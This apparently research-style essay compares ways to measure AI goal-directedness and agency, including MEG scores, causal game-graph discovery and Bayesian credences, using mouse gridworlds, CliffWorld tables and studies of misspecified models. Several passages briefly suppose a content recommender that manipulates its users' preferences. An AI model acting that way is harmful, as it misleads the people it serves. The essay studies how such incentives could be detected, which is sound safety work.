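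### When nobody knows the goal

Often an observer has only a vague suspicion about what a system's goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some way. For such cases, they let the observer specify a class of utility functions, compute MEG for each, and take the highest score.

If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three functions to try (it likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care), because all others are rescalings of these. With more complicated targets, a computer can search all the functions a neural network can represent by repeatedly adjusting the network to improve the prediction. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

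A high score for a variable doesn't show that the variable is the system's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, a mouse that gets cheese by reaching a certain square will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. They see this as a benefit because an evaluator needn't look arbitrarily far into the future. A system working towards an outcome next week will also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's state, provided that state captures everything through which the system affects the outcome.

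### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but the squares between them are a cliff. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would.

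Each policy received two scores. The known-utility score uses the environment's actual reward. The unknown-utility score is the highest found by searching over neural networks that each assign a value to every square.

In the first experiment, the agent makes the optimal move except when, with probability ε, it moves at random. Both scores fall towards zero as ε rises:

| Chance of a random move (ε) | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
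|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

This is the desired result, because no goal predicts a nearly random policy much better than guessing does. The known-utility score of 0.20 at ε = 0.5 is almost the same as the 80% mouse's score, so a raw score means little unless the task is also given.

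The second experiment used only optimal policies and varied the goal. The goal region grew from one square to four, which made it easier to reach:

| Squares in the goal region | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score falls by nearly half when the goal grows from one square to two. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies then do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The general trend supports this explanation, although the score rises slightly from three squares to four.

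The unknown-utility score hardly changes. With four goal squares available, the optimal agent still heads for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal containing only the nearest squares predicts its path better than its real reward does. This explanation seems right to me, and it is a reason for caution when using the measure to identify a system's goal. The researchers computed the policy to be optimal for the four-square goal, which scores 18.9, but the search found a different goal that scores 35.4. Somebody who mistook the highest-scoring goal for the real one would predict the agent's behavior wrongly if something blocked the nearest squares.

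In the top row, the search also fell short of the best score. It averaged 34.3, but the best score over all networks must be at least 37.8 if the network can represent the environment's true reward.

Across the two tables, a perfect policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8, while a policy that makes one random move in ten scores 2.4 (assuming that the other settings are the same). This drop is much steeper than the mouse's, probably because of the cliff. These agents blunder just as often when a blunder loses 10 points as when it loses almost nothing. In the model, a competent agent rarely makes blunders that lose many points, so the best fit is a far less competent agent. A neural network can learn a utility function that penalizes the cliff less, which would explain why its score drops only to 26.1.

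### Variables, situations and access

The always-left mouse scores 0 when the target is the cheese, but 0.69 when the target is which side of the grid it ends up on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be pointless. Orseau and colleagues tried to solve this problem of contrived goals by penalising long descriptions. MEG solves it by leaving actions out of the target, which works only if the evaluator picks a sensible target.

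A target can also leave out too much. An assistant that does whatever its user asks will look aimless if the target includes the assistant's actions but not the user's requests. A system's score will also be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed towards something that nobody thought to include.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this sort of relativity is unavoidable, because whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which causal variables one uses, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Before anyone can apply the measure, somebody has to decide whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, and whether cheese tomorrow would do. They conclude that the measure therefore shows only how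 well a formal model fits a system.

I accept the premise but not the conclusion. A car's speed depends on what you measure it against, but it has a right answer once you choose that reference. MEG likewise has a right answer once the task, the variables and the utility function are fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard do show that MEG can't measure "the goal-directedness of this system" if no variables are named.

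The score also depends on which situations the system gets into. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two corridors, each with ten cheese choices in it, and that it chooses perfectly in the first corridor and at random in the second. A mouse that enters the first corridor scores 6.9 nats and one that enters the second scores 0, even if the two follow identical rules everywhere except at the entrance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, and leave open whether measuring under experimental interventions would fix this.

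A high score in one setting also doesn't guarantee anything about another. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that knows exactly how each treatment works on its current patients. It then gets new patients, whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far but imply opposite treatments for the new patients, so even a perfect record of competent, goal-directed behaviour may not determine what the AI will do next.

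Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in trained agents. They trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, including shapes and a colour that had never been goals. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. But preferences from the first training stage survived the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences a lot. Two agents could therefore do equally well at the goal they were last trained on, with about the same MEG for it, and still pursue different objects elsewhere.

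The last, practical limit is that an evaluator can't compute MEG from observation alone. A recording of the mouse shows what it did, but step 3 also requires knowing what would have happened if it had done something else, so the evaluator needs to be able to run other policies in the same environment. That is easy in a gridworld but hard for a system that deals with real people. It is harder still when there are other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse racing for the same cheese, so what each mouse should do depends on what the other will do. Treating the second mouse as part of the environment would make the first mouse's score change whenever its rival changed tactics. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the computation may be intractable for large systems, and they ran their own experiments on a laptop.

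### An amount of what?

MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a continuous measure of goal-directedness, in keeping with Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. But they also interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and they explain the CliffWorld results in the same way. When they discuss the choice of variables, they conclude that MEG measures the evidence those variables provide about a policy's goal-directedness. They add that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

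That last remark is hard to reconcile with their definition. If being goal-directed just means being predictable from a goal, then a low score towards that goal is a low degree of goal-directedness towards it, not evidence of something further. If the score is evidence of something further, then the evaluator wanted to measure that further thing, and MEG is a sign of it. Because evidence changes credences, this second reading brings MEG close to the kind of number that Orseau and colleagues compute.

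MEG still isn't a credence, since it needs no prior, and its true value changes with retraining the mouse but not with watching it for longer. MEG is probably best described as the average amount of evidence that a policy would provide in one run through a task (0.19 nats is also the average log Bayes factor per run in favour of the 80% mouse over a random one). It therefore depends on both the policy and the task. A perfect mouse with ten choices scores ten times as high as a perfect mouse with one, even if it doesn't want the cheese more strongly.

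## What causal agent discovery outputs

The causal method of Kenton and colleagues produces a game graph, a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another and a label on every variable. A decision is something an agent chooses, a utility is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and every other variable is a chance variable. Colours show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. The graph shows whether there are any agents, what they control and what their goals are, but not the probability that this answer is correct or the degree of each agent's agency.

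### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The definition concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, so observing it in its usual ones isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent.

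The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is otherwise the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse can't see where it is before moving. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

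Aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left gets it with probability 0.30. In general, the advantage of aiming right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the mouse should aim right if p and q are both above a half or both below it, and left if only one is above. If p drops to 0.25, the mouse should aim left so that it slips to the right.

Kenton and colleagues show this kind of adaptation in a diagram by giving every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An arrow from q to the policy means that the mouse changes its policy when q changes.

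An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Pushing the mouse to the left changes D in one game but not the policy. To change q, the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the other side over many games, so that the mouse has time to learn. Once the policy stops changing, the experimenter determines it by watching many more games (strictly, infinitely many).

### From experiments to labels

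The method has four steps:

1. **Test each pair of variables.** Fix all the other variables, mechanisms included, then vary one of the pair and check whether the distribution of the other changes. If it changes under any setting, draw an arrow. The mouse example has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs.
2. **Mark the terminal arrows.** An arrow from one mechanism to another is terminal if it survives one test and fails to survive another. It must remain when the experimenter stops the first mechanism's variable from affecting anything further along, and it must vanish when the experimenter stops the second mechanism's variable from affecting anything.
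3. **Label the variables.** If a terminal arrow enters a variable's mechanism, the variable is a decision. If a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, the variable is a utility. The rest are chance.
4. **Colour the agents.** Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through others, belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, step 1 gives arrows from both p and q to the policy. The arrow from q remains after U's effects are cut off, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to care where the cheese is, and that arrow disappears. The arrow from q is therefore terminal.

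The arrow from p, which describes the ice, isn't terminal, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice if the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. So D is a decision and U is a utility, while X is a chance variable because the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

### Where the degrees disappear

Step 1 checks whether two distributions differ, but not by how much. Suppose four mice live on the same ice, and an experimenter moves the cheese from mostly on the right (q = 0.9) to mostly on the left (q = 0.1). Three of the mice respond, but only when their moves make a difference.

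| Mouse | Goes right when q = 0.9 | Goes right when q = 0.1 | Causal verdict | MEG when q = 0.9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adapter | 100% | 0% | Agent | 0.69 |
| Half-hearted adapter | 70% | 30% | Agent | 0.08 |
| Bare adapter | 51% | 49% | Agent | 0.0002 |
| Creature of habit | 100% | 100% | Not an agent | 0.69 |

The full adapter and the bare adapter get identical game graphs. The creature of habit gets the maximum MEG score, because going right is the best policy while the cheese doesn't move, but the causal method doesn't classify it as an agent. So neither the game graph nor the MEG score is a coarser version of the other.

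The graph also omits how fast a system learns. A mouse that learns the cheese's new position in three games gets the same graph as one that takes three thousand, because the experimenter measures the policies only after the learning has finished.

More information is lost between steps 2 and 3 because the labels depend only on terminal arrows. For example, a mouse that adapts when the cheese moves but never learns about the ice has no arrow from p to its policy. That arrow would not be terminal, so this mouse has the same game graph as one that adapts to both the cheese and the ice.

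This can matter for safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user. Everitt and colleagues had earlier judged the design safe because its game graph showed no incentive for the recommender to change the user's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations sway people would change the predicted clicks, and through them the recommender's policy. The arrows between mechanisms show this dependence, but the game graph is the same with or without it.

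*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for causal graphs in general. Two models can have the same graph but predict different outcomes for an experiment on a mechanism, so someone who knows only the graph can do no better than guess between them.

### What the correctness theorem covers

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers exactly the right game graph if five assumptions hold:

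- Every agent responds optimally to every intervention.
- An agent that has several equally good policies doesn't switch between them for no reason.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and the agents find out.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another and separate from other agents'.

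The method also needs the exact distribution of every variable under every intervention. The journal version's abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, therefore describes the method as finding agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Of the three mice that adapt, only the full adapter satisfies the optimality assumption. The method still labels the other two as agents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those labels are right. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which the method will find a decision, but they warn that it may then report decisions that aren't there.

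The method can merge or miss agents when the assumption about separate agents fails. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer. Both have the same utility, so the method merges them into one agent. In another example, one agent's choice affects only the other agent's utility, so the method labels that choice as chance and misses an agent.

Two samples of real data almost never have exactly the same frequencies. If a mouse goes right in 55 games out of 100 before the cheese moves and 48 out of 100 afterwards, it may have adapted slightly or not at all. The method requires a yes or no for each arrow but includes no rule for getting one from a sample.

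Another problem is the number of experiments, because the basic procedure tests each ordered pair of variables under every setting of the others. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 settings for each. In a comment below the Kenton and colleagues summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Kenton guesses that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, which accounts for the pairs but not the settings. The paper mentions faster discovery algorithms that require further assumptions.

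Everitt, another co-author, isn't very worried about this. In Kenton and colleagues' discussion on the forum LessWrong, he says that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and that the work's main value is conceptual. Knowing which experiment would settle a question helps people think clearly even if they can't run it. I think this is a fair defence of the method, and it also explains why the output doesn't include a credence. In a thought experiment, the modeller already knows how every variable would respond, so has nothing to be uncertain about.

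### One system, several verdicts

Even with perfect data, the labels depend on what the modeller puts in the diagram. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or incorrect.

| Variables in the model | Label for the thermometer |
|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Chance |
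| Thermometer, correct readings | Decision |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Utility |

Each label is reasonable in its own model. When the model includes all three variables, the designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings, and the thermometer is only a means to that end. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer is the variable that reflects the designer's choice. If it omits the readings, the thermometer is the furthest downstream variable that the designer cares about.

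The level of detail in a causal model can change the number of agents the method finds. In actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems, an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. The method finds two agents, an actor that aims for a high estimate and a critic that aims for an accurate one. A model that leaves out some of the internal variables has a single agent that aims for reward, and Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. Kenton expects coarser variables to change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though no one has proved this yet.

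The MEG paper's criticism goes further, because it concerns whether the method finds any agent at all. MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. MacDermott and colleagues object that the verdict is binary, and also that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse in their own example, which sees the cheese before it moves, has essentially the same causal structure as the mouse on ice. Whether the method finds an agent depends on whether the modeller designates some of the variables as mechanisms.

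Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, raised a related objection on the Alignment Forum. To apply the definition to a physical system, somebody has to decide what counts as a policy, such as whether a spinal reflex is one. Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers.

Everitt replied that repetition is a natural way to tell mechanisms from ordinary variables. An ordinary variable takes a new value in each game, while a mechanism is the rule that generates those values, and a learner can revise its rule between games. The paper's appendix illustrates this with a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its reward in the first round affects its policy in the second. If the modeller drops the first round's choice and reward from the diagram and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow from the reward mechanism to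 the policy remains.

This answers much of the objection, but it leaves the modeller to decide what counts as one game.

### Adapting within a conversation

The length of the game matters a great deal in deciding whether a language model is an agent. Kenton and colleagues don't generally count a frozen policy as an agent, and a deployed language model's weights are usually frozen. But even with frozen weights, if the model learns halfway through a conversation that two buttons on a web page have swapped functions, it can start pressing the other one.

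| What counts as one game | What can change between games | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the conversation | How the model acts in the rest of the conversation | An agent |
| One conversation, with no memory of earlier ones | Nothing | Not an agent |
| One episode of training | The weights | An agent only together with its training process |

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* describes the same choice more abstractly. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule itself counts.

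The first row of the table seems the most sensible for a model that can understand news about its situation. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents, partly because we can easily tell a human in words that an action now has different consequences. We can tell a language model the same way. Everitt has suggested a category of "proper agents", which have agency of their own and don't merely inherit it from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By the same reasoning, a model that adapts without retraining should qualify, at least for the changes it can handle.

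*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) explicitly allows for this. Richens and Everitt treat the change in the environment as an extra input to a fixed policy and ask how well the policy does without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there without first experimenting on them.

Roman Leventov argues in a LessWrong critique of the paper that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event. If so, there may be no length of game over which the policy stays fixed, and the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables becomes unclear. This is a serious difficulty when the system is a language model that replans after every message.

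The terminal-arrow tests are still useful here. A model told that two buttons have swapped might press the other one merely because the message sounds like an instruction to do so. To check this, an evaluator could tell the model that neither button does anything any more, and then that they have swapped. If the model chooses a button only for what it does, news of the swap should no longer affect which one it presses.

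### Adding a credence

An evaluator with limited data can replace the single graph with a probability for each possible graph. The credence that the system contains an agent is then the total probability of the graphs that have at least one decision:

P(agent | data) = Σ P(graph | data), summed over the graphs that contain a decision

Suppose, for example, that the half-hearted adapter goes right in 14 of 20 games before the cheese moves and in 6 of 20 afterwards. One hypothesis is that its rate of going right is the same throughout (no arrow), and the other is that the rates before and after are unrelated (an arrow). If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor in favour of an arrow is about 8.5. An observer who starts undecided ends up with a credence of 0.90 that there is an arrow.

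The bare adapter might well go right in 10 games out of 20 both times, which would lower the credence to 0.27. But if it played 20,000 games with the cheese on each side, and went right 10,200 times before the cheese was moved and 9,800 times after, the credence would rise to 0.97. The evaluator would then be nearly certain that it adapts, though only very slightly.

In a complicated system, almost everything affects almost everything else a little, so with enough data, the credence in an arrow could approach 1 for nearly any pair of mechanisms. The probability that the mouse's rate changes by at least, say, 10 percentage points would be more informative, but that requires an amount as well as a credence.

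Statisticians already have many of the methods needed for a full calculation. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) describes posterior probabilities as a natural way to express confidence in a causal structure. According to *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025), under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the true graph as the amount of data approaches infinity, and otherwise it shows how much uncertainty remains.

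There are several obstacles to using this machinery to find agents:

- **The number of graphs.** Three ordinary variables and their mechanisms allow 1,600 graphs, even before anyone marks the terminal arrows. Ten ordinary variables allow about 5 × 10⁴⁵. *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (2024), which deals with small numbers of experimental samples, notes that exact updating becomes intractable for general graphs.
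- **Independent mechanisms.** Many causal discovery methods assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that this fails whenever an agent is present, so such methods rule out agents from the start.
- **Loops.** Two agents that adapt to each other create a loop between their mechanisms, which many methods forbid. Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*, allow loops as well as hidden common causes, but their method uses observations and not experiments.
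- **Nonlinear responses.** The software in *cyclinbayes* (2026) also allows loops, but it assumes that effects are linear. The full adapter's aren't. Moving the cheese to the right makes it go right on normal ice and left on very slippery ice. If both kinds of ice are equally common, the average effect is zero.

These are general tools for causal graphs, and none is designed to look for agents. Even if somebody adapted them, the resulting credence would depend on the variables and game length the evaluator chose. More data could show whether a language model presses the other button, but not whether that counts as changing its policy.

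### Adding an amount

Adding a degree of agency is easier, because adaptation comes in degrees. In their forum post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can adapt to.

An experimenter could measure speed by keeping each change in place for different lengths of time and seeing how long the system needs to adapt. Richens and Everitt measure effectiveness by regret, the expected utility a system loses by not following the best policy. After the cheese moves to the left, for example, the best policy gets it 70% of the time.

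| Mouse | Regret after the cheese moves | MEG across both positions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Full adapter | 0 | 0.69 |
| Half-hearted adapter | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Bare adapter | 0.196 | 0.0002 |
| Creature of habit | 0.40 | 0 |

The last column follows a suggestion by MacDermott and colleagues that measuring MEG under interventions might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the usual situation. A single level of rationality has to predict the mouse's behaviour in both cheese positions, which are weighted equally. The creature of habit's score falls from 0.69 to 0, because assuming that it wants cheese predicts its moves perfectly in one position and gets them exactly wrong in the other. This combines the strengths of the two methods by keeping MEG's scale without rewarding a mouse for happening to have the right habit.

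Regret gives more information about how much utility a system loses by adapting poorly, but calculating it requires a known utility function. It can also make a system look adaptive when it isn't. A mouse that always moves at random has a regret of 0.20, which is only slightly higher than the bare adapter's and much lower than the creature of habit's.

Richens and Everitt also prove that if a system has low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the system's choices alone. The model becomes less accurate as regret increases, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification, so it doesn't apply to the mouse on ice.

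An evaluator could also use the mechanism arrows to score robustness. Kenton and colleagues have a procedure that derives, from a game graph, the mechanism arrows an ideal agent would have. The score would be the share of those arrows that the experiments found. The mouse that adapts to the cheese but not to the ice would get one out of two. This score would be crude, since it ignores the strength of each response, but it needs no new experiments.

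Other researchers have since proposed graded accounts that include adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) rates example systems by their degree of "functional agency", including a robotic gripper that partly compensates when some of its hardware becomes less responsive. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats a system and its environment as two parts that disturb each other, and uses information theory to measure the effects in each direction. It looks for features such as persistence and selectivity rather than equating agency with the amount of interaction.

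That paper also warns about randomness, and the warning applies to the causal verdict too. A mouse might secretly toss a coin before each game, seeking the cheese on heads and avoiding it on tails. It would go to the right half the time wherever the cheese was, so an experimenter who couldn't see the coin would find no adaptation. A model that includes the coin shows the mouse responding fully to every move of the cheese, and the method then labels the mouse an agent.

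## Why more evidence settles the probability but not the amount

On average, each run of the 80% mouse gives 0.19 nats of evidence that it is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. Bayes' rule turns that evidence into a credence, which connects the amount of goal-directedness to the probability. The connection also depends on how many decisions the observer has seen.

### From an amount to a credence

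The odds on a hypothesis are the credence in it divided by the credence in its rival, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, an observer starts with the logarithm of the prior odds and adds the log-likelihood ratio of each decision. If the system keeps the same policy and its decisions are independent, each one adds the same amount on average:

expected log posterior odds = log prior odds + n × expected log-likelihood ratio per decision

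Here n is the number of decisions. Suppose that the rival hypothesis is uniform chance, and that the observer fixed the goal hypothesis before watching, at exactly the policy that MEG would pick as the best fit. The log-likelihood ratio of a decision is then its log-probability under that policy minus its log-probability under guessing. The average of this difference is the MEG score, so

expected log posterior odds = log prior odds + n × MEG per decision

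(If a task has several linked decisions, n counts complete runs and the score is for a whole run.)

As the observer keeps watching, n grows but the score stays the same, so any score above zero, however small, eventually takes the credence to 1.

The equation can also be used to work back from a credence to the evidence behind it. An observer who starts from an even prior and reaches a credence of 0.98 has about 3.9 nats of evidence. That is about 0.19 nats per decision if it came from 20 decisions, but only 0.004 if it came from 1,000. A published credence would therefore be much more informative if it came with the prior and the number of decisions.

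### Two mice

The 80% mouse scores 0.193 nats a move, while a mouse that goes to the cheese 60% of the time scores 0.020. The observer starts undecided about each mouse, and the goal hypothesis uses each mouse's true success rate.

| Moves watched | Credence for the 80% mouse | Credence for the 60% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 50 | above 0.9999 | 0.73 |
| 191 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 |
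| 500 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

Both credences approach 1, while the amounts remain almost tenfold apart.

These typical values come from converting the expected log odds into a credence, but real records vary a lot. In about 40% of 20-move records, the 60% mouse gets to the cheese 11 times or fewer, and the evidence then favours chance, though only barely when the count is 11.

An observer can be equally confident that two systems are agents even when one has more agency than the other. Their credence is 0.98 for both mice after seeing 20 moves of the 80% mouse and 191 of the 60% mouse. Credences can also differ between two identical 80% mice. If the observer watches one for 5 moves and the other for 50, their credences are 0.72 and more than 0.9999. The observer can even have a higher credence for the 60% mouse than for the 80% mouse, as happens after 500 moves of the first and 20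 of the second.

### What the equation leaves out

The observer in the example knew each mouse's success rate in advance. Choosing the best-fitting rate afterwards would use the same moves twice, first to pick the hypothesis and then to test it. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all rates, but averaging can lower the credence that a mouse has the goal. If the 80% mouse gets to the cheese 16 times in 20, the credence falls from 0.98 to 0.91. If the 60% mouse gets there 12 times in 20, it falls from 0.60 to 0.28, so a typical record for that mouse is now evidence against its having the goal.

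The reduction in evidence grows slowly. For the 80% mouse it is 1.5 nats after 20 moves, 2.3 after 100 and 4.6 after 10,000, when the evidence is over 1,900 nats. Not knowing which of four equally likely goals a system has reduces the evidence by at most another ln 4, or 1.4 nats, however long the observer watches. Both reductions delay the credence's approach to 1 but don't prevent it.

The choice of rival matters more. The equation compares the goal with uniform chance, and a device can predict moves much better than chance. The lopsided mouse always finds the cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right. Its MEG is 0.193, the same as the 80% mouse's, so when the rival is chance, the credence that it is an agent rises just as fast. If the rival is instead a device that follows the lopsided rule exactly, the device predicts the moves better than the goal does, by 0.164 nats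 a move. The credence then typically falls to 0.04 after 20 moves and 0.0003 after 50, and it approaches 0 as the moves continue, although the amount of agency hasn't changed.

### When neither hypothesis is right

The lopsided mouse fitted one of the hypotheses exactly, but real systems rarely do. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them matches the process that produced the data.

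When neither hypothesis matches the system's true policy, the average evidence per decision is the difference between their Kullback–Leibler divergences from that policy. Each divergence measures how far the hypothesis's log-probability for the system's decisions falls below the true policy's, on average. If the divergence is 2.1 nats per decision for the device hypothesis and 2.0 for the agent hypothesis, each decision adds an average of 0.1 nats of evidence for "agent". After 100 decisions, the typical credence in "agent" is above 0.9999, even though the agent hypothesis predicts the system badly.

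One might hope that the credence would at least stay near 0.5 when both hypotheses are equally bad. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that it usually doesn't. Their simplest example is a fair coin and an observer who considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. With equal priors, the posterior odds for the 60% hypothesis are

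(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(heads − tails)

A surplus of 12 heads is enough for a credence of 0.99. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the surplus of heads or tails is typically around 30, and in a million tosses it is around 1,000. The surplus shrinks as a share of the tosses, but the odds depend on its absolute size. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of experiments with 1,000 tosses and 0.9% of those with a million. In the rest, the observer is nearly certain of one false hypothesis or the other, with an equal chance of each.

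A mouse that moves at random would have the same effect on an observer who considered only a 60% cheese-seeker and a 60% cheese-avoider.

If one hypothesis is slightly less wrong than the other, its probability eventually approaches 1, but that can take a lot of evidence. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". When they replace the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is closer to the truth than 60% is, the 60% hypothesis still gets a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of experiments after 1,000 tosses. The chance of this error stays above 1% until after more than 11,600 tosses.

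Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Bayesian programs often give an evolutionary tree a probability close to 1, yet biologists can change the model or the choice of species and get a conflicting tree whose probability is also close to 1. Each analysis combines a tree with a simplified account of how DNA changes, so every combination is somewhat wrong. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from a known tree and analysed it with a slightly wrong account of those changes. With sequences of 10,000 sites, a wrong tree got a posterior probability above 0.99 in 16.6% of the data sets.

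Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in economics. A well-known paper had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the resamples, one version got a probability above 0.99, but across those resamples five different versions did so.

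They also found that, in linear regression, a log Bayes factor varies more from one sample to the next when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they underestimate the noise in the data. Orseau and colleagues' comparison seems to have at least the first two problems, because their agents plan with a map that their devices lack. The theorem doesn't cover gridworlds, so this is only a reason for suspicion. An evaluator who has recorded many separate runs could check by repeatedly resampling them and recomputing the credence to see whether it flips between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

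### Remedies that keep the two hypotheses

Collecting more data makes the influence of a poor prior fade, but generally not that of a poor model (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

Another remedy is to give the evidence less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, raise the likelihood to a power called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 ignores the data. They fitted curves to data in which about half of the points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the correct line. Although the correct line was the simplest candidate, the ordinary posterior moved to more and more complicated curves as the data grew. With 100 points, their method chose a learning rate of about 0.4 from the data, which gave much better predictions.

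In the equation for the mouse, the learning rate multiplies the evidence. At a rate of 0.4, a typical record of 20 moves by the 80% mouse gives a credence of 0.82, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary rule. This is a sensible precaution, but a fixed rate only slows the credence's movement toward 0 or 1. For the fair coin, the same rate would raise the share of moderate posteriors after a million tosses from about 0.9% to about 2%.

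Adding the missing hypothesis works better, if somebody can think of it. An observer who also considers a fair coin will soon conclude that the coin is fair, just as adding uniform guessing corrected the conclusion about the random triangle. Yang and Zhu discuss the equivalent for evolutionary trees, which is allowing several species to split off at the same moment. They object that such splits may be biologically implausible and that allowing them makes the posterior extremely sensitive to the prior.

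### A posterior over the amount

A better remedy is to stop asking which of two hypotheses is true and estimate how far the system lies between them. Suppose that on each move the mouse seeks the cheese with probability w, and otherwise moves at random. A seeking move always goes the right way and a random move does so half the time, so

P(towards the cheese) = w + (1 − w) ÷ 2 = (1 + w) ÷ 2

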